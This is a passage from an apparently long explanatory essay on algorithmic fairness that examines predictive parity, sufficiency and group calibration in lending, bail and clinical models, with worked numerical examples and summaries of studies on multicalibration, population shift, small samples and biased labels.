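The last term cannot be negative, and I(A; R) cannot exceed I(A; X), because a score cannot contain more information about the group than the features it is computed from. The left side is therefore at least I(A; Y) − I(A; X), which is above zero. In the income example, the features contain no information about the group and the outcome contains about 0.07 bits, so sufficiency is impossible.

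Features that pass this test may still be inadequate. Suppose the bank also learns which of two districts an applicant lives in. The district matches the applicant's group 90% of the time and has no other connection with income or repayment. The features now contain about 0.53 bits of information on the group, far more than the outcome does. But at any score, the repayment rate must be between 35% and 65% in group 1 and between 5% and 35% in group 2, so the two rates can be equal only at 35%. Everyone from group 1 with that score would need to have a low income, and everyone from group 2 with that score a high one. The bank cannot sort people this way unless the district always matches the group.

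Scores can sometimes satisfy sufficiency without using the group attribute. Benger and Ligett found such scores in a simulated population where group membership affected the outcome even among people with the same features. No such scores existed in another simulated population, where the features carried 0.035 units of information about the group and the outcome carried 0.044.

The theorem also applies to corrections the bank makes later. If a model's output contains too little information about the group, the bank cannot restore sufficiency by processing that output further unless it adds the group attribute or new features. This is a problem for methods that remove group information from a model's internal representations.

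### When other features reveal the group

Defenders of the calibration argument can reply that a real lender may have hundreds of features, which together reveal the group anyway. The excess-risk theorem supports their argument if the features nearly identify the group, or if people with the same features repay at similar rates in both groups.

The district example shows how the first condition works. These are the calibration errors, in percentage points, of the best score that uses income and district:

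| District matches group | Average error | Error where it matches | Error where it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 80% | 9.6 | 6 | 24 |
| 90% | 5.4 | 3 | 27 |
| 99% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 29.7 |

As the district predicts group membership more accurately, the average error almost disappears, but the error grows for people who live in the other group's district. A creditworthy member of group 1 who lives there gets a score almost 30 points too low. An audit that reports only each group's average could miss these errors.

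The reply also depends on which features the lender may use. On the Adult dataset, withholding sex from the model barely affected calibration, but that dataset records whether a person is a husband or a wife. An American lender cannot replace sex with marital status, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers both.

If the reply is right, it also weakens the case for withholding the attribute. When an applicant's race can be predicted from other features, a model can treat people differently by race without receiving the attribute. A ban on the attribute therefore damages calibration most when it actually keeps group information out of the model.

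### A test on ten datasets

Withholding the group attribute would make little difference if ordinary features usually revealed the group. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *An Operational Perspective to Fairness Interventions*. They suggested that predictive parity had received less attention because its solution seemed obvious, but they doubted that the solution was enough, because organisations often lack group data or have reasons not to use it.

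They use "predictive parity" to mean sufficiency, and measure it by the calibration error of the worst-calibrated group. Six of their datasets came from American census surveys, and the others were Adult, COMPAS, a German credit dataset and a bank marketing dataset. The training sets ranged from 600 to about 412,000 people, with two to six groups. The researchers tested nearly 400 variations of more than 20 methods, using neural networks and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. They trained on 60% of each dataset, tuned on 20% and tested on 20%, and repeated this three times.

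They then compared methods by how much group data each one needs. The last two columns give the number of datasets, out of ten, on which the best method at each level of group data had a lower error than every method that needs less.

| Group data available for | Methods | XGBoost | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning only | Choosing settings, or fitting one correction for everyone, with the worst group in mind | 7 | 1 |
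| Training and tuning | Penalising poor calibration in the worst group | 3 | 7 |
| Training, tuning and decisions | Attribute as a feature, or per-group calibration | 7 | 8 |

Knowing the group at decision time helped on most datasets. For XGBoost, it helped on seven. Including the attribute as a feature was the best method on five of them, and calibrating each group separately was best on the other two. For neural networks, each of these methods was best on four datasets.

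Methods that used no group data did not consistently beat a model tuned only for accuracy. These included standard corrections such as Platt scaling, and multicalibration applied to groups defined by other features. Hsu and colleagues suggest that a correction for the whole population mostly helps the largest group, while the worst-calibrated group is often the smallest.

Using group data only before deployment was a useful compromise. The researchers' new training method adds a second penalty to the usual loss:

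total loss = prediction loss + γ × (calibration loss of the worst group)

The number γ sets how much the second part counts. The method concentrates on whichever group currently has the worst calibration, so it can improve that group's scores without needing to know anyone's group later. It worked well for neural networks on all six census datasets, but less well on the German, COMPAS and bank marketing data. Overall accuracy varied little between methods. On average across the census datasets, XGBoost was better calibrated than the neural networks at every level of access.

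The study is good evidence that ordinary features often fail to replace the attribute. It is weaker evidence of how much this matters, because it counts how often each method won but not by how much. Some comparisons are also noisy, since the smallest group in the COMPAS training data had only six people. On three datasets for XGBoost and two for neural networks, knowing the group at decision time brought no improvement over methods that needed less access to the attribute. The study also measured scores rather than decisions, so it does not show how large the PPV gaps would be after applying a cut-off.

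### Guessing who belongs to which group

An organisation that lacks the attribute can try to infer it. A common American method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines census data about surnames and neighbourhoods:

P(group | surname, place) ∝ P(group | surname) × P(place | group)

Suppose 70% of people with an applicant's surname belong to group 1 and 30% to group 2. One in 1,000 members of group 1 lives in the applicant's neighbourhood, compared with four in 1,000 members of group 2. Multiplying each group's share of the surname by its rate per 1,000 gives 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 and 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, so the probability that the applicant belongs to group 1 is 0.7/1.9, or 37%. The method assumes that surname and neighbourhood are unrelated within each group. It tends to work better for Hispanic and Asian Americans than for Black Americans, many of whom share surnames with white Americans.

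Calibrating each group works poorly when the bank has to guess people's groups, even if its guesses are fairly accurate. Suppose 100 people from each group score 0.40, and 50% of those in group 1 and 20% of those in group 2 would repay. The bank guesses correctly for 80% of each group. The people it labels as group 1 then include 80 from group 1, of whom 40 would repay, and 20 from group 2, of whom four would repay, so it gives them all a new score of 0.44. By the same calculation, it gives everyone it labels as group 2 a score of 0.26. With correct labels, the scores would be 0.50 for group 1 and 0.20 for group 2.

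The average new score is 0.40 in the real group 1 and 0.30 in the real group 2. The scores differ by about 11 points before rounding, while the true repayment rates differ by 30 points. Guesses that are right 80% of the time close only 36% of the gap, and guesses that are right 95% of the time would close 81%. In general, the fraction of the gap closed is (2q − 1)², where q is the fraction of guesses that are correct, if the groups are the same size and the mistakes are unrelated to repayment.

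Wrong guesses about a borrower's group are often related to repayment, which can also distort an audit. A method that relies on neighbourhoods identifies Black borrowers most easily in places where most residents are Black. If borrowers in those places have lower incomes and miss more payments, the audit will underestimate how often Black borrowers repay overall. Jiahao Chen and colleagues showed in 2019 that such errors can make a disparity look larger or smaller than it is. Guesses are more useful if the bank can check them against a sample of people who have reported their own group.

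Guessing an applicant's group does not overcome the theoretical limit either. If the bank infers the group from features that its model already has, the guess adds no information. If it adds surnames to the model just to infer race, it may break the law it was trying to work around. CFPB's *Comment for 1002.6* says that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act generally does not prohibit practices that are neutral on their face, but a score adjustment that depends on an applicant's probable race is not neutral. The European Union's highest court ruled in 2022 that information that indirectly reveals a sensitive characteristic can receive the same protection as the characteristic itself, so a bank that infers ethnicity would probably still need to satisfy Article 4a.

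## Whether calibration holds with few data, changing populations and wrong labels

Even if the bank knows every applicant's group and may use it, it has to estimate repayment rates from past borrowers to calibrate each group's scores. Those estimates can be inaccurate because a group has too few borrowers, new applicants differ from old ones, or the bank's records of who repaid are wrong or incomplete. Several of these problems also affect equalized odds and demographic parity, so they count against predictive parity only where they affect it more.

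### How few borrowers are too few

Suppose a group has 300 past borrowers, and the bank sorts them by score into ten equal bins of 30. If 20% of the borrowers in a bin repaid, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8 / 30) = 0.14

The true repayment rate could plausibly be from 6% to 34%. To reduce the margin of error to 3 percentage points, the bank would need about 680 borrowers in each bin, or 6,800 in the group.

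Small bins also mislead auditors. Even if the scores were perfectly calibrated, chance would make the observed rate in a bin like this differ from the score by about 6 points on average. In a group of 30,000, the difference would be about 0.6 points. An auditor who compared the two groups would find worse calibration in the small one even if the scores were equally well calibrated for both.

The other criteria have similar problems. Suppose group 2 from the original lending example had only 300 members, with the same rates as before:

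| Quantity | People it depends on | Rate | 95% margin, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 300 applicants | 15% | 4 |
| True positive rate | 60 repayers | 60% | 12 |
| PPV | 45 approved applicants | 80% | 12 |
| Repayment rate in one of ten bins | 30 applicants | 20% | 14 |

Small groups therefore make equalized odds about as hard to check as equal PPV. Demographic parity is easier to check, because the approval rate uses every applicant and the bank does not need to know who repaid. Group calibration is the hardest, because it requires an accurate estimate of the repayment rate at every score.

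Liu and colleagues proved that no learning method can avoid this problem in general. Let n be the number of people in the training data and p the smallest group's share of them, so that pn is the number of people in that group. They constructed prediction problems in which any score learned from the data has a substantial chance of a calibration gap in that group of at least

C / √(pn)

where C is a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified. The same limit applies to the sufficiency gap. With 10,000 borrowers, a group that makes up 10% of the data has 1,000 members and a limit of 0.03 × C. A group that makes up 1% has 100 members and a limit of 0.1 × C, about three times as high.

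The square root comes from sampling error. Even a bank that gave everyone in a group the same score would have to estimate the group's base rate. With 100 borrowers and a base rate of 20%, the standard error of that estimate is 4 percentage points, and quadrupling the number of borrowers would only halve it.

In the same constructed problems, the excess risk of ordinary training is at most of order 1/n, however small the group is. A model can therefore have almost the lowest possible overall loss and still be poorly calibrated for a small group. The theorem describes the worst case, but real data may be easier, especially if the small group's outcomes follow the same pattern as everyone else's.

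### Learning about one group from the others

In *On Learning Fairness and Accuracy on Multiple Subgroups*, Shui, Xu and colleagues (2022) developed a method for data with many small groups. They warn that ordinary training may not produce sufficiency when a large model has only a few examples from each group. Training a separate model for each group would not solve this, because each model would overfit, learning chance patterns in its few examples.

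Their method alternates between two steps:

1. For each group, it trains a model on that group's data, with a penalty for moving far from a model that all the groups share.
2. It then moves the shared model as close as possible to all the group models.

The shared model makes the final predictions, so the method needs the group attribute for training but not for decisions. Its error depends on the total number of examples across groups, so having many groups can make up for having few examples in each.

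Shui and colleagues tested the method by predicting whether Amazon reviewers gave at least four stars out of five. They treated each of 200 reviewers as a group, with 75 to 400 reviews per group. They also predicted whether online comments were toxic, comparing four groups defined by race. On both tasks, the sufficiency gap was about 3 percentage points smaller than with ordinary training. Accuracy fell slightly on the reviews and hardly changed on the comments.

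With almost no penalty, the group models overfitted and the sufficiency gap was large, but with a very strong penalty they learned almost nothing from the data, and accuracy on the reviews fell to 55%. Even with the new method, the gap on the reviews was around 0.2, although some of that is probably sampling noise because each person wrote so few reviews.

Sharing information between groups works only if people with the same features have similar chances of the outcome in every group. Shui and colleagues assume this, and they acknowledge that a bank would otherwise need enough data from each group. The assumption would not hold for the two groups in the earlier income example.

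### Correcting scores for overlapping groups

Scores that are calibrated for women and for men may still be miscalibrated for young women. Multicalibration addresses this by requiring calibration in every group on a long list, including overlapping groups. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) proposed it partly to stop lenders from giving everyone in a disadvantaged community the same score, as the bank in an earlier example did to one district's residents.

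A score is α-multicalibrated if, for every group on the list and every score v, the average chance of repayment among members who score v is within α of v. The definition is looser for very small sets of people. The list can contain any group that a simple rule can pick out from the data, such as a group defined by a combination of up to four characteristics.

Their algorithm starts with any set of scores and repeats a simple correction:

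1. Look for a group on the list and a score v for which the members' average repayment rate differs from v by more than α.
2. Move those members' scores to the repayment rate.
3. Search again, because the change may have upset the calibration of an overlapping group.
4. Stop when no such group remains.

Suppose a bank has 100 applicants of each kind below and starts by giving everyone a score of 0.5. It lists four groups: women, men, younger people and older people.

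| | Would repay | Initial score | After correcting by sex | After correcting by age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger women | 70 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Older women | 50 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Younger men | 50 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Older men | 30 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Women repay at a rate of 60% and men at 40%, so the bank first changes their scores to 0.6 and 0.4. Among younger people who now score 0.6, 70% would repay, so the bank raises their score to 0.7. It corrects the scores of older women, younger men and older men in the same way. The first correction makes the scores of older women and younger men worse, and the second repairs them. Younger women are not on the list, but the bank finds them because it checks younger people separately at each score.

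The procedure has to stop because every correction reduces the average squared distance between the scores and the true probabilities. In the example, this distance falls from 0.02 to 0.01 to zero. This is also why multicalibration loses little accuracy. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that a multicalibrated score can have a squared error at most 6α higher than that of the best model in any chosen collection.

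The main cost is data. Their algorithm needs a number of examples proportional to

log(number of groups) / (α^5.5 × γ^1.5)

where γ is the share of the population in the smallest group. Adding groups is cheap because of the logarithm, but halving α takes about 45 times as many examples. Later methods do better. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) reports that for a finite list of groups, the number of examples needed grows with the cube of 1/ε, where ε is the permitted error averaged over scores. Halving ε then takes about eight times as many. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* notes that the usual correction procedures still need at least the fourth power.

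Equalized odds and demographic parity have the same problem with overlapping groups, since a bank can equalise approval rates by sex and by age and still approve few young women. Michael Kearns and colleagues extended those criteria to large collections of groups at about the same time. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues argue that calibration is easier to extend, because correcting miscalibration brings scores closer to the truth, whereas equalising error rates may not. But multicalibration applies to scores, so it does not guarantee equal PPV after a cut-off.

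### When the extra correction helps

Whether multicalibration improves on ordinary training seems to depend on the model and the amount of data. *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* describes more than 40,000 runs of multicalibration algorithms on five tabular datasets, each with 10 to 20 groups. For neural networks, random forests and logistic regression, multicalibration reduced the calibration error of the worst-calibrated group by at most 0.01 on three of the datasets and by 0.03 to 0.07 on a fourth, which contains mortgage applications. On the fifth, the improvement was not statistically significant.

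The correction can also do harm. On a dataset of medical expenses, the original algorithm raised a neural network's worst-group error from 0.086 to 0.104 and lowered its accuracy from 86.4% to 83.5%. One reason is that the correction requires keeping some data out of training. On the mortgage data, setting aside 40% gave the best calibration for the worst-off group, but setting aside 10% gave the best accuracy.

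Multicalibration was more useful for images and text, where it reduced the worst-group error in five of six cases. For one model that classified tissue images, the error fell from 0.07 to 0.02. However, simpler corrections sometimes worked as well or better. For a language model that detected toxic comments, multicalibration reduced the error from 0.060 to 0.043, while isotonic regression applied to all groups together reduced it to 0.032.

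Newer algorithms have produced more favourable results. Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *MCGrad*, describe a method that Meta uses on hundreds of models. Users name the features that matter, such as age and country, and the method automatically searches for badly calibrated combinations of them. It trains decision trees on the features and the current score, updates the score, and repeats until the loss on separate data stops falling.

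On 11 public datasets, the method reduced the error across a very large set of groups by 56% on average, compared with 1% for the original algorithm and 10% for isotonic regression. On short lists of groups chosen in advance, the average reductions were 54% for the method, 36% for the original algorithm and 16% for isotonic regression. These comparisons make the method look somewhat better than it is, because the model it corrected was logistic regression, which cannot easily represent interactions between features. Part of the improvement probably came from adding a more flexible model.

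Meta's products were a harder test because 27 of their models already used decision trees and Platt scaling. The new method significantly outperformed Platt scaling on 24 of those 27. Among another 120 models, overall calibration improved for 86%. But Tax and colleagues measured only predictive performance and overall calibration on these models, so the results do not show how much any particular group benefited.

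*Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025) takes the reasonable middle view that ordinary training sometimes leaves little to correct, but a correction usually reduces the error further. For a bank with a well-trained model, a few groups and a modest amount of data, a simple correction is still the first thing to try.

### When the population changes

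A score that was calibrated last year may not be calibrated now. Suppose a recession reduces group 2's base rate from 20% to 10%, while repayers in the group still have the same mix of scores as before, and so do defaulters. Each score then corresponds to new odds of repayment:

new odds = old odds × (odds at the new base rate / odds at the old base rate)

The base-rate odds of repayment fall from 20/80 to 10/90, which multiplies the odds at every score by 0.44. Only 40% of applicants who score 0.6 would now repay, and 80% of those who score 0.9. With the cut-off unchanged, group 2's PPV falls from 80% to 64%, while group 1's stays at 80%.

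The true and false positive rates do not change, because the model still treats repayers and defaulters as it did before. Equalized odds is therefore more robust to this kind of shift. Demographic parity is not, because group 2's approval rate falls from 15% to about 9%.

Other kinds of change affect the criteria differently:

| What changes | Group calibration | PPV | True and false positive rates | Approval rate |
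|---|---|---|---|---|
| The base rate, while repayers and defaulters each keep their mix of scores | Fails | Changes | Stay the same | Changes |
| The mix of applicants, while people with the same features repay as before | Holds for the best possible score | Usually changes | Usually change | Usually changes |
| How often people with the same features repay | Fails | Usually changes | Usually change | Stays the same |

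No criterion holds under every kind of change. The example with 200 applicants in each group illustrates the second row. If group A's applicants came to have the same mix of scores as group B's, each score would still be accurate, but group A's PPV would fall from 75% to 63% and its false positive rate would rise from 24% to 32%.

Medical studies have measured cases of the first kind. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* presents a model that predicts which children with Kawasaki disease, an illness that can damage the heart's arteries, will develop serious aneurysms. These aneurysms occurred in 2.4% of patients in Suzhou and 9.7% in Fuzhou, and this difference left the model miscalibrated. If nothing else differed between the two cities, a score of 5% that was right in Suzhou would correspond to a risk of about 19% in Fuzhou. The researchers corrected the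 model by adding the same constant to every patient's log-odds, which is equivalent to changing only β in Platt scaling.

Calibration can also worsen gradually within one place. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* cites EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths after heart surgery and quickly went out of date as patients' outcomes improved. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* examines intensive care in the Polish region of Silesia from 2010 to 2020. The associations between several risk factors and death changed over the decade, but a model based on earlier patients still ranked later patients well by risk. It mainly erred by predicting too many deaths in the final period, which a single constant can correct.

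*Emerging algorithmic bias* followed three models that predict death, readmission and pneumonia after surgery. Calibration and accuracy got worse in all three between 2014 and 2023. A monitoring system recalibrated the death model twice, the readmission model six times and the pneumonia model four times. The system measured calibration only across the whole population, which can hide a change in a small group. If a group makes up 5% of patients and its risk rises by 10 percentage points, the overall rate rises by only half a point.

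Applying the same correction to everyone can also introduce errors when only one group has changed. After group 2's base rate fell, the bank would find its scores too high on average. If it lowered everyone's scores by the same constant, group 1's would become too low and group 2's would remain too high. The bank needs a separate correction for group 2, which brings back the problem of small samples.

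Frequent updating can also make calibration worse. *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* reports simulations in which a model that was never updated became steadily less well calibrated when the rate of events changed. When the rate stayed constant, however, updating the model left it less well calibrated than leaving it alone. A bank with few recent borrowers in a group may therefore have to choose between an outdated correction and a noisy one.

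### When the records are wrong

More data cannot help if the recorded outcomes are wrong in the same way every time. Suppose a hospital correctly records every man who has heart disease but only 80% of the women who have it. Among women whose true risk is 0.5, the records show disease in 40%, so a model trained on those records gives these women a score of 0.4. The scores look perfectly calibrated if the hospital checks them against the same records. But among patients who score 0.4, 40% of the men and 50% of the women have the disease.

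PPV can mislead in the same way. If the recorded PPV is 60% for both sexes, the true PPV is 60% for men and 75% for women.

An algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care had a similar fault. As Shui and colleagues recount, Black patients were at higher risk of severe illness than white patients with the same score. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found that this happened because the algorithm predicted medical spending rather than illness. The health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so a score could predict spending accurately and still understate Black patients' needs.

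Zhang, Salaudeen and Ghassemi (2025), in *On Group Sufficiency Under Label Bias*, worked out when errors of this kind break sufficiency. With two outcomes, the reasoning is short. Let r be the share of a group's true cases that the hospital records, and f the share of healthy members whom it wrongly records as ill. Then

recorded rate = r × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

true rate = (recorded rate − f) / (r − f)

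If r and f are the same in both groups, equal recorded rates imply equal true rates, so a model that satisfies sufficiency on the records also satisfies it on the true outcomes. If r or f differs between the groups, the second formula gives each group a different straight line. These lines cross at most once, so the true rates differ at every score except possibly one.

Their theorem covers any number of outcomes. It splits a group's true sufficiency gap into two parts, one from any gap in the recorded outcomes and another from the difference between that group's recording errors and the average errors. Ordinary training tends to remove the first part but leaves the second. The theorem assumes that errors depend only on a person's true outcome and group, so it would not cover a hospital that missed mild cases more often than severe ones.

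Zhang and colleagues also propose a method for reducing the gap. During training, it estimates how well the score predicts the true outcome, both alone and together with the group. If adding the group improves the prediction, the score does not satisfy sufficiency, so the method adds a penalty. The true outcomes are not available to the method, but it can correct for the recording errors if their rate in each group is known. The finished model does not need the group attribute.

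They tested the method on eight datasets of tables, text and images, ranging from 856 to 1.4 million examples. Four contained real labelling errors, and in the other four they added errors to one group's labels. The results below are for the four datasets with added errors. They compare ordinary training on the wrong labels, the same training with the penalty, and ordinary training on the correct labels. AUROC measures ranking quality, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

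| Dataset | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, with penalty | Sufficiency gap, ordinary | Gap, with penalty | Gap, correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.029 | 0.016 | 0.013 |
| Census income | 0.731 | 0.736 | 0.040 | 0.033 | 0.003 |
| Law students | 0.581 | 0.708 | 0.108 | 0.072 | 0.018 |
| Crime rates | 0.741 | 0.748 | 0.075 | 0.065 | 0.046 |

With the penalty, results on Adult nearly match those with correct labels, but results on the other datasets do not. Results also varied with the training loss, and with one alternative loss the penalty raised the sufficiency gap on census income from 0.030 to 0.054. A small sufficiency gap alone is a poor reason to choose a model, since the smallest gap on the law student data, 0.050, came from a model with an AUROC of 0.257, which ranks students much worse than chance.

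The researchers also obtained these figures with unusually good information. They gave the method the true error rates and used correct labels to choose its settings. When they estimated the error rates instead, the penalty still generally reduced the gap, but ranking improved less. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that estimating such error rates from the records alone requires further assumptions. A hospital could re-examine a random sample of patients to estimate them, but a court cannot easily find out about offences that never led to an arrest.

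Wrong labels also distort measurements of equalized odds. Suppose 500 of 1,000 women have heart disease, and the model has a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 15% for both sexes. If the hospital misses a random fifth of the women's cases, the women's true positive rate still appears to be 60%, but their false positive rate appears to be 22.5%, because some of the women recorded as healthy are ill. The model then seems to violate equalized odds although it satisfies it, and adjusting the model to remove the apparent gap would create a real disparity.

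Wrong labels cannot distort a check on demographic parity, because the check does not use outcomes. Zhang and colleagues cite simulations by Wick and colleagues in which enforcing demographic parity on biased labels made predictions of the true outcomes more accurate. Zhang and colleagues also found that earlier methods for training fair models on biased labels concentrated on demographic parity and equalized odds, and that none addressed sufficiency. The general imbalance in research therefore extends to work on wrong labels, a problem that calibrating each group cannot solve.

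### When nobody sees the outcome

A lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it can observe the positive predictive value but not the false omission rate or the true positive rate. Zeng and colleagues see this as an advantage of predictive parity over equalized odds. Group calibration does not share this advantage, because the lender cannot check it below the cut-off.

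The missing outcomes leave almost everything else uncertain. In the original lending example, the bank knows that 300 of its 375 borrowers in group 1 repaid. Its true positive rate for that group is 100% if none of the 625 people it refused would have repaid, and 32% if all of them would have. The range in group 2 is even wider, from 12% to 100%. The bank can still check demographic parity, because it knows whom it approved.

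A model trained only on past borrowers can also produce wrong scores for the people the bank refused. Suppose 100 applicants look identical in the bank's records. A loan officer interviews them and approves the 20 who seem most reliable, of whom 16 repay. Of the 80 the officer refuses, 32 would have repaid. A model trained only on the borrowers' records and repayments will predict an 80% repayment rate for applicants like these, although the true rate is 48%. If officers were more selective with one group than the other, the error will differ in size between them. An audit of past loans would not detect this, because the score is accurate for the people who received them.

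The bank can find out more by lending to a random sample of the applicants it would otherwise refuse. With 100 such loans in group 2, it could estimate a FOR of 9.4% to within about 6 points. If a repaid loan earns 7 and a default loses 3, these loans would lose about 206 in total, compared with the 750 that the bank earns on its 150 ordinary loans to that group. The bank could also use the sample to check the true positive rate, which equalized odds depends on, and the calibration of scores below the cut-off.

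When a court deciding bail detains everyone a model labels high-risk, it never learns how many would have reoffended, so it cannot observe the model's positive predictive value (PPV). It can observe the false omission rate (FOR), because it releases the people labelled low-risk.
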